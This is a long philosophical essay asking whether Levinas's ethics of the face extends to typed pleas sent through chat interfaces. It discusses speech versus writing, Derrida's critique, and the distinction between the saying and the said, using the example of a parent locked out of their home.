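# Whether the Levinasian face reaches a language model through text and interfaces

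## What did Levinas mean by the face?

Emmanuel Levinas (1905–1995), a Lithuanian-born French philosopher, held that ethics begins in the encounter with another person's face. By "face" (*visage*) he meant the way another person presents themselves and makes a demand on me. He denied that this was the same as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the late 1920s he studied under Martin Heidegger and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which tries to describe experience as people live it, before they explain it. Levinas applied this method to the experience of being faced by someone and having to answer. He developed the idea in *Totality and Infinity* (1961, English translation 1969) and recast it in *Otherwise than Being* (1974).

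The denial matters now that people type their troubles to chatbots, a situation Levinas never had to consider. A chatbot is a service that lets people exchange messages with a language model, a program that engineers train on text to predict what comes next and then train further to answer users. Suppose someone types: "My landlord has changed the locks and I'm outside with my daughter. Please help me." Nobody sees a face. But if the face was never a visible thing, perhaps nothing essential is missing, and the plea makes the same demand that the parent would make on a doorstep. Whether that follows depends on what Levinas meant, and his own passages support more than one reading.

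### Ethics before ontology

Philosophers call the inquiry on which all others rest "first philosophy". Traditionally this was metaphysics or theology, and Heidegger made it ontology, the theory of what it is for anything to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, Levinas made ethics first philosophy, though he offered no ethical theory in the usual sense. He described an encounter that he thought makes people responsible before they have reasoned about it.

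Levinas's case against ontology starts from what happens to a thing when we know it. To know something is to place it under a general term I already have, such as "hammer" or "tenant", so whatever was strange about it drops out. This is harmless with hammers, but Levinas thinks that with people it is a kind of domination, and he calls ontology, when it comes first, "a philosophy of power". He points out that after I have classified a person, I can still tell him so, and he may object. When I make a claim about being in general, I make it to someone whom the claim does not contain. As Levinas puts it, "One does not question oneself concerning him; one questions him." The relation to the person I am talking to therefore comes before any theory about what he is.

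The argument proves less than Levinas wants. It shows that a theorist needs somebody to talk to, which a follower of Heidegger can accept, since Heidegger also held that human existence is existence with others from the start. Levinas acknowledges this but objects that in Heidegger the relation to others still rests on a prior understanding of being. Even if Levinas is right about that, needing a partner in conversation doesn't mean owing that partner anything. The obligation must have another source, which Levinas finds in his description of the face.

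### From image to demand

Levinas borrows the structure of this description from Descartes. In the Third *Meditation*, Descartes noticed that the idea of the infinite is unlike his other ideas, because a finite mind can have it even though the infinite itself exceeds anything such a mind could hold. Descartes went on to argue that God exists. Levinas leaves the proof aside and keeps the structure of a thought that relates to more than it can contain. He claims that this happens whenever another person faces me. I have some idea of my neighbour, and then she speaks and the idea falls short. Levinas writes "the Other", with a capital, for a person considered as someone who always exceeds my idea of him or her. The face is his name for the way the Other appears, "exceeding the idea of the other in me".

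Levinas adds that the face "at each moment destroys and overflows the plastic image it leaves me". "Plastic" has the sculptor's sense here, of something moulded and then fixed. Levinas accepts that I come away from a meeting with an image of the person, but he argues that the image stays fixed while the person can go on contradicting it. More information would not change this, because the person could contradict a more detailed image too.

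A few pages later he restates this contrast as one between disclosure and revelation. A thing is disclosed when it appears in the light of some purpose of mine, as a tool, an obstacle or a case to process. In revelation, the other person does the presenting and I receive it. Levinas says that the one who expresses coincides with what he expresses. Smoke is a sign of fire and a signature is a sign of whoever signed, but either sign can be present without what it stands for. In expression, as he uses the word, the person is present to their own words and gestures and can correct me when I misread them. He calls this attendance, and it is also why he ranked speech above writing.

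Expression in this sense does not reveal a person's inner life, since Levinas says that a person who expresses himself remains free to lie. In his view, even a liar has turned to another person, because lying requires it. This distinction is useful for thinking about pleas. If the landlord never changed the locks, the message is false, but it is still an open question whether someone turned to another person in sending it.

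Levinas also describes the Other's look as a gaze that "supplicates and demands", and says that it can supplicate only because it demands. The Other is destitute, and his stock figures are the stranger, the widow and the orphan. But the Other also stands above me, like a teacher or a master, someone I would address with the formal *vous*. The person facing me has a claim on me that doesn't depend on my kindness, even though they have no means of enforcing it.

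Murder is Levinas's test case. A bullet to the heart easily kills a person, so if the face resists murder, its resistance cannot be physical, and he calls it ethical. He says the first thing the face expresses is "you shall not commit murder". People often disobey this command, but on his account they cannot undo the fact that it concerned them. He treats less drastic appeals the same way. I am free to give or refuse, and I can shut myself off from the appeal, but I have still been called on. The summons is this demand, which singles out the person who meets it as responsible.

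Answering it takes practical help, not only an attitude. Levinas writes that to recognize the Other "is to recognize a hunger", and he says repeatedly that no one can approach another person with empty hands. The parent on the step needs an open door, a bed for the night, or at least the phone number of someone who can arrange one.

In *Levinas and the face of the other*, his chapter in a companion to Levinas's work, the German phenomenologist Bernhard Waldenfels asks why the ban on killing should come first. He distinguishes reckoning with the worst in human affairs from relying on it, and asks why anybody would listen to a voice whose first word was a prohibition. He also brings up Virgil's line about the infant who knows its mother by her smile. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but it matters little here, because applying Levinas to a plea for help requires only his combination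 of need and claim, which does not depend on the ban on killing coming first.

### Eye colour, shoulders and backs

In the radio conversations that became *Ethics and Infinity* (1985), the French philosopher Philippe Nemo asked Levinas what a phenomenology of the face would be, meaning a study of what happens when I look at someone face to face. Levinas doubted that there could be one, because phenomenology describes what appears, and a look is already a way of knowing. Someone who notes a nose, a forehead and a chin has turned to the other person as to an object. The best way to meet a person, he said, is "not even to notice the color of his eyes".

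Levinas's remark about eye colour warns against cataloguing a person's features, not against looking at them. An optician fitting a coloured lens has to notice the colour of the eyes, but a friend of someone in tears may not be able to say afterwards what colour they were. Levinas goes on to allow that perception may well dominate the relation with a face, and insists only that what is specifically *face* does not reduce to it. Eyes also appear throughout *Totality and Infinity*, where he writes that the eye "does not shine; it speaks" and describes eyes as defenceless and unprotected.

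A reader can list the features of a typed message, such as its good spelling, polite register, housing topic and high urgency, as easily as the features of a face. Text is therefore not the best way to meet people merely because it hides the colour of the writer's eyes. Someone who reads the parent's two sentences and first thinks "tenancy query" is treating the words the way Levinas warned against treating the eyes.

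Other passages suggest that facial features are neither necessary nor sufficient for a face in Levinas's sense. Late in *Totality and Infinity* he says that the whole body can express as the face does, and he names "a hand or a curve of the shoulder". On the same page he writes that a dead face becomes a form, a mortuary mask, and no longer appears as a face, though its features remain.

Levinas takes his most striking example from Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*. In "Peace and Proximity" (1984, reprinted in *Alterity and Transcendence*, 1999), he recalls a scene in which relatives of political prisoners queue for news at the Lubianka, the secret police headquarters in Moscow, and can see only the backs of the people in front. In the English extract published in *Partisan Review* (Grossman, 1986), Yevgenia, who is waiting her turn, realises for the first time how expressive a human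 back can be. People crane their necks as they come up to the window, and their backs, with the shoulders raised and tense, seem to be sobbing and screaming. From this scene Levinas draws a definition of the face as "the extreme precariousness of the other".

The queue extends the idea of the face further than the shoulder did. In *Totality and Infinity* the nakedness of the face consists in its having "turned to me". At the Lubianka everybody has turned away from Yevgenia, towards an official who is about to refuse them, and nobody is asking her for anything. If these backs are faces, then a person can make a demand on me without meaning to, just by being exposed in my presence. Levinas seems to accept this, since he immediately goes on to speak of a demand that concerns me. It is still a large concession, because it means that being a face may depend mostly on exposure, and not on deliberately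 addressing someone. A typed plea obviously addresses someone, but it is less obvious that it has this kind of exposure.

### Does a face need a body?

Someone might argue that because the face is not the visible features, and a back can also serve as a face, nothing visible is essential to it. A face could then exist without a body.

Levinas's examples don't show that the face can do without a body. Each replaces one part of a living body with another, such as a mouth with a shoulder or a pair of eyes with a back. The mortuary mask even suggests the opposite, because the dead man still has his features but lacks life. Levinas also says that the ethical dimension opens "in the sensible appearance of the face". The face breaks through its visible form, so it must have one. The nakedness he describes includes that of a cold body, and hunger, his standard example of the ethical demand, belongs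 only to beings that eat.

When Levinas writes that by his face the Other "is disincarnate", he is denying that the other person is an incarnation of God. The sentence can look like evidence that a face needs no body, but it would be strange to read this theological point as also claiming that people have no flesh. Levinas also writes that the Other presents himself "without the intermediary of any image or sign". This excludes typed messages, which consist entirely of signs, even though ruling out images might seem to help the case for a face in a chat window.

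Waldenfels makes the strongest case that the face is bodily. He distinguishes the ordinary sense of "face", the frontal zone with the eyes and mouth, from a wider, emphatic sense, "the other's corporeal self-presence", which arises when we are exposed to a gaze or an appeal. The wider sense is easier to hear in the languages Levinas spoke than in English: the Hebrew *panim* stresses the act of facing, and the Russian *lico* can mean a face, a cheek or a person. But Waldenfels insists that this sense is "no mere metaphor" that frees the face from the body. For Levinas, the other is a being that hungers, enjoys, suffers and works, and its otherness is not hidden behind the person we see, hear and touch.

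Yet Waldenfels opens the same chapter with nearly the opposite claim, that the face announces the other's "corporeal absence". I think he means both.

The other person appears in the body in front of me, but is never simply there for me the way a chair is. He also reports that the emphasis changed in *Otherwise than Being*, where Levinas stopped calling the face a phenomenon and came to describe it as a trace, the mark of someone who was never present in it as content. This loosened the tie between the face and presence, but Levinas still connected the face to flesh, and in the later book it has skin that ages and wrinkles.

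Kølle (2026), in *Levinas's Ethics in the Age of Social Media*, concludes more strictly that the face requires physical presence. He says Levinas always pictured the Other as physically present, such as a stranger who speaks to me in the subway or a foreigner who knocks at my door. This is a fair description of Levinas's examples, but they don't establish that presence is necessary. Kølle sees the difficulty and asks why the face has to be in front of me if it is not there for me to look at. He answers that only a present person is too close for me to turn into a representation that I can store and manage. This is a strong objection to finding the face in an online profile, his main subject, but a weaker one to finding it in a message from someone waiting outside a locked door for a reply.

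Two claims have been conflated here. The first is that whoever makes the demand must have a body, which can be cold or hungry or shut out of its home. Levinas's texts support this about as firmly as they support anything. The second is that this body must be in the presence of whoever receives the demand. His examples and his description of the face as "a living presence" suggest this, but he gives little argument for it apart from his argument for attendance. The parent on the step meets the first condition but not the second, because the reader of the message is somewhere else.

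### The others on the step

The parent's situation also involves the daughter, who has asked for nothing, and the landlord, who may have a court order or may have no right to touch the locks. Levinas calls everyone other than the person facing me the third party. "Peace and Proximity" describes the third party as "other than the neighbour, but also another neighbour", someone whose claim on me is equal to the first. I then have to compare people whom the face presented as beyond comparison, and ask which of them comes first and "What have they already done to one another?" Justice begins with these questions and brings laws, courts and institutions. Levinas had already written in *Totality and Infinity* that the third party looks at me in the eyes of the Other, so the others are present from the start of the encounter.

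Levinas says in passing in the essay that persons have to keep watch over the state, because they cannot be content with filing cases under a general rule, "as the computer is capable of doing". He was writing in 1984, about machines that followed rules somebody had written for them. Language models mostly do not work like that, so we can't use the remark to decide whether one of them could be answerable to the parent.

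On a doorstep, the parent would speak to a neighbour in person. A message to a chatbot is written, passes through an interface and goes to a model, so the main question is easier to handle in three parts. The first is whether writing can carry the face, a doubt that would also arise over a letter to a friend. The second is what the interface does to the face. The interface is everything between the person and the model, including the screen, the filters and the operator's instructions, and it would matter even if a human being were reading at the other end. The third is whether the receiver can be summoned. A perfect channel would not help here, because Levinas describes the one summoned as having a home and goods of its own, being able to give them or hold them back, and having to answer for that choice.

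## Why did Levinas rank speech above writing?

Levinas had a low opinion of writing in *Totality and Infinity* (1961), where he says that "Oral discourse is the plenitude of discourse" and describes written signs as a mute language. If he is right, the parent's message would have been at a disadvantage even if no machine had been involved, and so would a letter to a friend. But his reasons concern what speakers can still do to support their words after saying them, much more than the sound of a voice, and some typed messages let the writer do the same.

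### Coming to the aid of one's words

Levinas thinks that words become fixed, as an image of a face does. After I say something, other people can quote it, misread it or use it against me. But while I am present, I can return to it to explain, correct or withdraw it. Levinas calls this attendance, or coming to the assistance of one's word. It keeps the spoken word from slipping into the past, where the written word already is.

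On this account, anyone who tells another person something also offers to answer for it. If the parent tells a neighbour at the door that the landlord has changed the locks, the neighbour can ask when it happened and whether there was any notice. Levinas likens this offer to giving one's word of honour, and even a liar relies on it. A written statement keeps its meaning, but the person who made it is no longer present, so written language, as he puts it, "has again become signs". He says "again" because speech had kept the sign together with the person who gave it.

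Levinas compares knowing people through what they leave behind to burglary, because we enter their inner life while they are out. In a trial, he says, the exhibits and the file fit several stories, and only the accused, by speaking, can help the judges sort them out. Without that, the judges decide about someone in absentia. Levinas admits in passing that this speech also "lies and dissimulates", and a lying defendant may mislead a court that the documents would have put right. The hearing matters because the judges have to deal with someone who can contest what they make of him, not simply because it gives them better information than the file. A housing officer who finds the parent's message in a folder a week later is in the same position as a court without a defendant.

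### What Levinas took from the *Phaedrus*

The idea that words need assistance comes from Plato. *Totality and Infinity* cites his *Phaedrus* more often than any other text, as Critchley notes in *Philosophical Eros*. In that dialogue, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered the invention of letters to King Thamus, who replied that people who relied on writing would stop using their memories and would seem wise without being so. Socrates then likens written words to painted figures, which look alive but keep silent when someone questions them. He adds that written words reach people who have no interest in them as well as people who understand them, and that when someone abuses a piece of writing, "it always needs its father to help it" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation). He contrasts writing with the living word, which a teacher plants in a learner's mind, and which can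 defend itself and knows to whom it should speak.

Levinas keeps Socrates's comparison of writing with painting, but his concern is different. Socrates is concerned with knowledge. Just before the comparison, he teases Phaedrus for caring who the speaker is, and recalls that people were once content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it told the truth. Levinas could not have said this, because he cares first that somebody is speaking. Cervato (2023), in *Painting, Writing and Voice*, finds this change already in Levinas's 1952 lecture "L'écrit et l'oral", where Levinas complained that writing neither answers questions nor raises new ones. Cervato reads this as a move from seeing writing as unresponsive to seeing it as irresponsible, since Levinas connects responding to a person with answering for something.

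Cervato also cites a passage from another dialogue, the *Protagoras*, that weakens the case for speech by showing that it can have the same fault as writing. Socrates complains there about orators who are just like books. They cannot reply when asked to explain a point, and they make long speeches without letting anyone else talk.

*Totality and Infinity* contains similar admissions. Levinas says that a manner of speaking can be observed just as clothing or furniture can, and that I am absent from my speech, taken as an activity, as I am from everything else I produce. He also says that once someone has presented himself and come to his own assistance, "all signs can serve as language". So he ranks words higher when somebody is present to support them, whether they are spoken or written. In 1961 this usually meant ranking speech above writing, because a writer was seldom present when a message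 was read.

### A plea worded for effect

Speech can also fail by persuading in the wrong way. In the chapter "Rhetoric and Injustice", Levinas says that rhetoric approaches the other person "not to face him, but obliquely". A speaker who wants someone's agreement wants it given freely, but rhetoric (Levinas's examples are propaganda, flattery and diplomacy) seeks it by treating the listener's freedom as if it had a nature that a skilled speaker could work on. Levinas calls this violence, and violence above all, because it corrupts a freedom that ought to be incorruptible. He would not call force applied to an inert thing violence. He uses "justice" for conversation that faces the other person without such devices.

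The parent wrote "I'm outside with my daughter" rather than just "I'm outside", perhaps because parents know that people help children. On a strict reading, mentioning her for that reason is already rhetoric. But Levinas concedes that all discourse contains some rhetoric, so a little of it can't disqualify a plea. The face itself pleads, so wanting the other person to say yes can't be the fault either, and the fault must lie in how the person is brought to say it.

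The parent's daughter is a good reason to help, even after the reader notices why the parent mentioned her. But if someone pastes the same paragraph into forty chat windows and changes the child's age to suit each reader, the wording works only as long as the reader doesn't see what it is for. Levinas never makes this distinction himself, but it fits his complaint that rhetoric corrupts freedom.

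Condemning every calculated plea would be harsh. People who depend on officials learn which phrases get a reply, and someone with nowhere to sleep will use them. Levinas says the rhetorician talks to others as if to an infant or "a man of the multitude", which suggests a speaker with more power than the listener. But he also counts flattery as rhetoric, and flattery is often used by the weaker party, so he doesn't clearly exempt the desperate from his criticism.

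*Addressing alterity* suggests another reply. It argues that besides persuading, rhetoric addresses someone, and that this exposure to another person comes before any meaning the listener takes away. If so, a manipulative plea can still be a genuine appeal to somebody, much as Levinas thought a lie could be. The reader may have good reason to resent the wording but must still decide what to do about the locked door.

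### Derrida's reversal

The best-known objection to Levinas's ranking comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, in his 1964 essay "Violence and Metaphysics". In the version reprinted in English in *Writing and Difference* (2001), Derrida asks whether everything Levinas says about speech and writing could be reversed. He poses his reversals as questions, some of which are stronger than others.

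He suggests that writing can assist itself, because it allows time and escapes the pressures of the moment. This is true of composing a message. At a keyboard the parent can delete an angry sentence, add the address and guess what the reader will want to know, while a person in tears on a doorstep may manage none of this. But this help covers only the questions the writer foresaw. Socrates's complaint was that writing cannot answer the questions readers actually ask, so Levinas's reason for ranking speech higher stands on this point.

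Derrida also proposes that the writer, by being absent, "expresses himself better as other" than a speaker does. This points to a real tension in Levinas, who says that the Other always escapes my grasp but prefers to have the Other in front of me. Someone absent would seem to escape better. Yet Levinas doesn't value absence for its own sake. In his account, other people exceed my idea of them partly because they can contradict it, and an absent writer cannot. A reader alone with the parent's message may decide that the parent is exaggerating, and nothing on the page will change to correct that.

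The 1952 lecture complicates this reply. As Cervato reports it, Levinas warned against readers who respond to an author's absence by reconstructing the author from biography and circumstances. Such readers stop listening and watch the writer talk as if he were a curious foreigner. They care as little whether the text is true as an archaeologist cares about using a prehistoric axe. Levinas's remedy was to interpret the text as addressing the reader now, which he thought restored something like a dialogue. Cervato finds him closer to Derrida here than to Plato, who wanted the author back. So even the early Levinas thought that a reader could help a text whose author is absent. But because the reader supplies this help, it isn't evidence that an author is present to answer for the text.

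Derrida's objection about violence is stronger. He suggests that writers may renounce violence more fully than speakers because they forgo the effects of their signs. A speaker can wheedle, and it is embarrassing to refuse someone standing in the doorway, but a reader can put a letter down and think. By the standard of Levinas's own chapter on rhetoric, the letter often leaves more freedom. Derrida immediately qualifies the point, adding that a writer may want only to multiply signs and may forget the other person. He concludes that speech and writing may each have a violent and a nonviolent side, so choosing one over the other does not settle the question of violence. This seems right, and Levinas had partly conceded it by finding rhetoric in every discourse.

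Derrida still grants that writing is nothing without the possibility of living speech, and that in this sense it will always be secondary. He says that separating writing from that possibility makes room for "a grammar or a lexicon without language, for cybernetics or electronics". The philosopher David Gunkel has since applied Derrida's critique of speech to language models.

Direk (2007) defends Levinas in *Attending one's own words*, arguing that Derrida conflates a face's attending its own manifestation with a speaker's attending his or her words. According to Direk, Levinas's preference for living speech defends exteriority, what lies outside me, and not the speaker's interior life. This clears Levinas of wanting a speaker who fully possesses a private meaning. It also makes the voice less essential to his view, because a person can disrupt my idea of them by any means that lets them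 reply. Derrida therefore defeats the claim that speech is better in itself, but not the requirement that someone be able to answer.

### A book, a letter, a telephone call and a live chat

Suppose the parent publishes a memoir of the eviction ten years later. The memoir addresses nobody in particular, and a reader with a question will find only the answers the author has already written down. This is close to the case Socrates described. Pinchevski (2014) points out in *Levinas as a Media Theorist* that it is also Levinas's own case, since he had to argue for the superiority of speech in writing. In several places Levinas even attributes his claims to "this book" rather than to himself. Pinchevski thinks it is unclear how the teacher attends to his teaching in those passages. Levinas later gave books more credit, because they call for other books and for interpreters.

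Levinas denies that the relation to another person is something we add to a finished inner monologue, "like an address added to the fabricated object one puts in the mailbox". He was writing about thought, but the remark also fits a letter of appeal. Someone who writes "Please help me" is addressing a particular reader from the start.

The writer of a letter can also answer questions, though only by the next post. That delay hardly matters in a correspondence about philosophy, but in this case it may mean a night outdoors. If the writer dies in the meantime, the letter becomes an orphan in Plato's sense, even though its words stay the same. Derrida recalls in *Adieu to Emmanuel Levinas* (1999) that Levinas repeatedly defined death as non-response in lectures of 1975–76.

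On the telephone, the parent has a voice and can answer at once, but the two people are in different places and cannot see each other. If the face required a shared room, a call would fall short however good the line was. In his eulogy for Levinas at the cemetery in Pantin on 27 December 1995, Derrida recalled that Levinas seemed to fear at each moment of a telephone call that he would be cut off. Between sentences, and sometimes in the middle of one, Levinas would say "allo, allo", mainly to check that the other person was still there.

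This is a friend's memory, from a speech about a man who would no longer reply, and years of bad phone lines could have produced the same habit, so it can't settle a point of doctrine. Still, Derrida describes a fear of silence at the other end, not of being unable to see anyone. This fits the argument of *Totality and Infinity* better than a demand for physical presence would.

In a live typed chat, the parent is still at the other end while someone reads. For simplicity, suppose the reader is a human volunteer. The volunteer asks whether there is anywhere warm to wait, and the parent types that the café on the corner closes at ten. The volunteer takes "my landlord has changed the locks" to mean a dispute about rent, and the parent says no, the rent is paid. Unlike the painted figures in the *Phaedrus*, these written words have their author present to explain them and correct the reader.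 The chat therefore meets Plato's condition and addresses the main reason Levinas gave for preferring speech, and it does so better than the orators' monologues in the *Protagoras*.

A chat window lacks some of what Levinas valued in speech. He says that the language of the eyes is impossible to dissemble, and chat offers nothing comparable. The volunteer can't tell whether a long pause means tears or a weak signal, or whether the person typing now is the one who started the conversation. Hearing a voice on the telephone would restore some of this. Levinas was surely too confident about eyes, since plenty of people lie with a steady gaze, but not seeing them is still a real loss. The volunteer also can't see that someone is cold and tired, as a neighbour at the door could without asking.

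Attendance in a chat is also easy to lose. When the parent's battery runs out, the sentences stay on the screen, and a colleague who opens the transcript the next morning can read them all but cannot ask the parent anything.

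## What is the difference between the saying and the said?

The colleague who reads the transcript the next morning has every word the parent typed. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas would have said that the parent was no longer there to support those words. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), he distinguishes the said from the saying. The said (*le Dit*) is the content of what someone communicates, which other people can record, repeat and analyse. The saying (*le Dire*) is the act of turning to someone and being exposed to them in speech, whatever the content. The transcript keeps the said. If it also keeps something of the saying, writing can do more than Levinas allowed in 1961, even after the writer has gone.

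Some readers think Derrida's 1964 essay pushed Levinas into this change. Pinchevski finds a partial admission in "Signature", a short autobiographical text in which Levinas says he now avoids the ontological language he still used in *Totality and Infinity*.

### What a form leaves out

A housing office could record the parent's message in a form as "tenant, locks changed by landlord, one child present, currently outdoors, help requested." Two hundred other people might produce the same entries. The office could add a box for the daughter's age, which is missing, but no box could hold the parent's turning to someone. A box holds a description, and reading that somebody has appealed for help is different from being the person they appeal to.

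Both sentences of the message contain the saying and the said. The parent is already turning to the reader when giving the facts about the locks, and "Please help me" also has content, which is why the form could record it. *Saying What Can't Be Said*, an article on the language of *Otherwise than Being*, makes the general point that Levinas describes two dimensions of one language, not two kinds of language.

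Levinas places the saying before any convention, which distinguishes it from J. L. Austin's speech acts, though the two can look alike. Austin separated what a sentence means from what a speaker does in uttering it, such as asking, promising or warning. These acts depend on conventions that speaker and listener share, and an observer can record them by type. According to *Oralidad y escritura* (de Navascués, 2026), the saying's priority to convention makes it prior to both speech and writing, so it is neither oral nor written and nobody can record it.

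Small talk gives some idea of what Levinas means. Two neighbours who remark on the rain learn nothing from each other, but it would be rude for either to stay silent, and the remark acknowledges that the other person is there. The "allo, allo" that Derrida remembered from Levinas's telephone calls has even less content. When the said has so little content, the saying is easier to notice, though it never occurs alone.

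In *Otherwise than Being* the saying mostly belongs to the person who answers, so the term needs some care when applied to a plea. Levinas describes the saying as taking "the form of responsibility for another" (p. 47 of the 1981 English translation), whereas the parent is asking for help. But he also described language from the side of the person who receives it. Lemberger (2020) quotes a 1986 meeting with philosophy students at Warwick, where Levinas said that language begins in the face, which calls even in its silence, and that "Language is above all the fact of being addressed". So both the parent's appeal to a reader and the reader's response can count as saying. The message then contains at most half of what Levinas describes, and the rest depends on who reads it.

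### Speaking as contact

Levinas had worked out much of this in "Language and Proximity" (1967). The essay starts from his familiar point that we grasp things through general terms, and adds that a name lets us identify a thing as the same while its appearances change. If that were all language did, communication would be secondary, a way of passing on thoughts that were already complete.

But a speaker also speaks to someone, and Levinas asks whether the relation to the listener could be one more piece of knowledge. That knowledge would need its own general terms, valid for a further audience, and so on without end. A finite thinker might simply have to live with this regress, so Levinas objects instead that speech would become the solitary activity of a mind that treats other people as more subject matter. The speaker must therefore relate to the listener in some way other than knowing,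 which Levinas calls proximity, meaning ethical nearness. He writes, "Whatever be the message transmitted by speech, the speaking is contact."

Levinas compares speech to touch. A hand on a child's forehead can be checking for fever, but the same hand can also be a caress, which isn't meant to find anything out. Levinas thinks touch is an approach before it becomes an examination, and remains one throughout. Speech has the same two sides. Before any message, one person gives another a sign whose only content is that they are in contact. In the same essay, he likens language to a battering ram because it can break through the limits of culture, body and race, and he says it doesn't need a system of signs that both people already know.

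The model of touch would rule out letters if taken literally, but Levinas says that proximity is not the spatial closeness an onlooker could observe. He also says that tenderness spreads from the human face and skin over things people have handled. "The letters traced" are one item in his long list, which also includes trampled places, relics and the inflections of a voice. He had handwriting in mind, and no hand forms the strokes of a typed character. Still, six years after he called written signs a mute language, he was prepared to find some nearness in them.

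### Trace, echo and interruption

If the saying is not part of the content, Levinas has to explain how a reader or listener encounters it. He uses three images, each for a different purpose.

Levinas develops the trace most fully in another essay, "Meaning and Sense". A detective, a hunter and a historian all follow traces, but they treat them as signs and infer from each mark what made it. Levinas contrasts these with the marks a criminal leaves while wiping away his fingerprints. The criminal meant nothing by them, but they show that he passed. A letter also carries a trace in this sense. A graphologist may study the handwriting for hidden intentions, and a reader of the parent's message may take a misspelling as evidence of cold fingers, but both are reading signs. For Levinas, the trace is what remains after all such inferences, namely that in the sending of the message "someone passes,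 purely and simply".

The trace becomes stranger in *Otherwise than Being*, where Levinas writes that the trace of saying "has never been present" and that it obliges me (p. 168). This sounds false of the parent, who typed the message at a particular time, but his point seems to concern the reader's position. When I hear my name in the street, I have already been called by the time I recognise it, and I had no earlier chance to consider whether to let myself be called. Levinas writes in "Language and Proximity" that "consciousness is always late for the rendezvous with the neighbor." This describes the experience of being addressed well, but it gives less support to the claim that the address belongs to a past that was never anybody's present.

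The image of an echo concerns the hearer. On page 27 Levinas says that we catch the echo of the saying in the said, and on page 47 that putting something into words does not entirely deaden it. An echo grows faint, and people making enough noise of their own will miss it. A volunteer on the fortieth message of the night may still classify every message correctly while hardly noticing that people are writing to them. The image misleads in one respect, because an echo repeats a sound that a microphone could have picked up at its source. Levinas doesn't think there was ever an original that a better instrument would have captured, and he needs the idea of the trace to rule that out.

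Interruption concerns what happens to the order that the saying enters. In "Phenomenon and Enigma" a stranger rings Levinas's doorbell and interrupts his work. The visitor draws Levinas into his difficulties and troubles Levinas's good conscience. Soon everything has an explanation, and the visit has become part of the day. Levinas asks whether the explanation covers everything that happened, or whether a neighbour had approached in a way that it leaves out.

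The difficulty returns whenever someone writes about an interruption, because the sentence that reports it is not itself interrupted. If the clerk notes "caller distressed", the parent's appeal becomes another entry in the file. Levinas sees the same problem in his own book. On page 169, he wonders whether he is "at this very moment" blocking the way out he has been looking for throughout. On page 152, he says that the voice of transcendence, his word for what exceeds anything I can grasp, has to fall silent "as soon as one listens for its message".

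### Why the saying needs the said

For Levinas, the said is more than an obstacle. On page 43 he asks whether it is necessary, and whether it is possible, for the saying to enter "into a proposition and a book". He answers that it is necessary, and on the next page he says that ethics itself requires it.

If the parent's message had contained only an appeal, its reader would have been willing to help but wouldn't have known how. Because the message mentions a landlord, locks and a child, the reader knows to look for a locksmith, a housing lawyer or a bed for two. The third party needs the said even more, since nobody can compare unstated claims. Pinchevski reports the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's suggestion that Levinas writes from the place of the third party and of justice. A book about responsibility is written for everyone, so it has to put into general terms what each reader experiences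 as a demand on him or her alone.

Levinas also calls this a betrayal. Once the parent's appeal is in the file, it becomes an instance of unlawful eviction that anyone can quote, count or set aside. He doesn't want to give up files, however. On page 43 he sets the task of awakening the saying that the said has absorbed, which in practice means going back over one's own statements and unsaying what they made too definite. A clerk does something similar by phoning the person behind the case number. But "betrayal" seems too strong a word for most of these cases. The parent wrote to get something done, and would have more reason to complain if a reader was deeply moved but wrote nothing down.

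### Books that call for other books

De Navascués finds three attitudes to books in *Otherwise than Being*. In some passages the book is a device for gathering lost time and holding it in memory, which puts it wholly on the side of the said. Elsewhere Levinas says more neutrally that the saying becomes fixed and turns into books, law and science. On page 171, he writes that books belong to a world they don't include. They have prefaces and forewords, they are interrupted, they "call for other books", and in the end someone interprets them in a saying distinct from the said.

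This gives writing more than Levinas gave it in 1961. A book no longer depends on its author's coming back to defend it, because readers can reopen what it settled by disagreeing, annotating and writing further books. But Levinas begins the passage by conceding that in writing the saying does become a pure said, so other people have to save the book afterwards. Those who quote the passage enthusiastically tend to leave this concession out. De Navascués observes that Levinas still privileges the voice elsewhere in the work, where the central figure is a witness who speaks. He concludes, largely from Levinas's Jewish writings, that Levinas distrusted writing only when people treat it as sacred, like an idol, and nobody interprets it aloud.

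Levinas goes further in his essays on Paul Celan and Shmuel Yosef Agnon, collected in *Proper Names* (1976). Celan, a German-language poet who survived the Holocaust, wrote that he saw no basic difference between a handshake and a poem. Levinas takes up this idea and says that things do appear in Celan's poems, but "in the movement that carries them toward the other". Agnon wrote prose in a Hebrew full of scripture, and Levinas argues that the singing in it, through which a dead language sounds again, matters rather than the story. The writer doesn't have to be present in either case, since the poem approaches its reader by the way it speaks.

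Levinas's remarks on Celan fit the parent's two sentences rather well, since the parent mentions the locks and the daughter only to reach somebody. Levinas's remarks on Agnon fit less clearly. If the saying of a text lay in its music, a clumsy plea would have less saying than a graceful one, and Levinas can hardly want that.

The same problem arises in Derrida's reading of Levinas. He returned to Levinas in "At This Very Moment in This Work Here I Am" (1980), whose title he assembled from phrases that recur in *Otherwise than Being*. He asks how Levinas can make room for something wholly foreign to the language of being while writing in that language. Derrida answers by comparing the text to a fabric. Levinas tears the thread of his argument, then has to sew it up to continue, and the stitches stay visible. A single tear would not be enough, because one interruption soon becomes a topic like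 any other, but a series of them keeps the said from becoming final.

Derrida also worries about what a reader owes such a text. In "Meaning and Sense", Levinas had said that a work done entirely for another person requires ingratitude, because thanks would return it to where it started. A perfectly faithful commentary would return Levinas's thought to him in the same way, so Derrida sets out to write a faulty one. An automatic reply that begins "You have told us that your landlord has changed the locks" is similarly faithful to the message, but it only repeats the parent's words.

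Pinchevski extends Derrida's puzzle to media in general, asking how a medium can store more than it stores and transmit more than it transmits. A medium can't literally do this. He answers that the surplus is the fact of transmission rather than extra content, and that a text transmits this fact along with its content. Levinas calls this "giving a sign of this giving of signs". A missed call, for example, has no message, but I learn from it that someone was trying to reach me. Pinchevski also looks for this surplus in recorded sound and film. In books, he finds it in Levinas's mannerisms, such as the long strings of near-synonyms for the saying on page 161, which keep him from fixing on any one definition.

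A parent on a doorstep doesn't write like page 161. If self-interrupting prose were what let the saying through, *Otherwise than Being* would address its readers better than a cry for help does. Pinchevski, writing for another purpose, says that being responsible for someone requires no philosophy, while teaching people about responsibility does. This distinction avoids that result, because self-interrupting prose belongs to the teaching. It shows readers of philosophy something they would otherwise turn into a thesis, which a plea doesn't need to do. Pinchevski adds that the saying of a written text resembles that of speech in form but not in substance, a modest claim for an argument that starts from so large a question.

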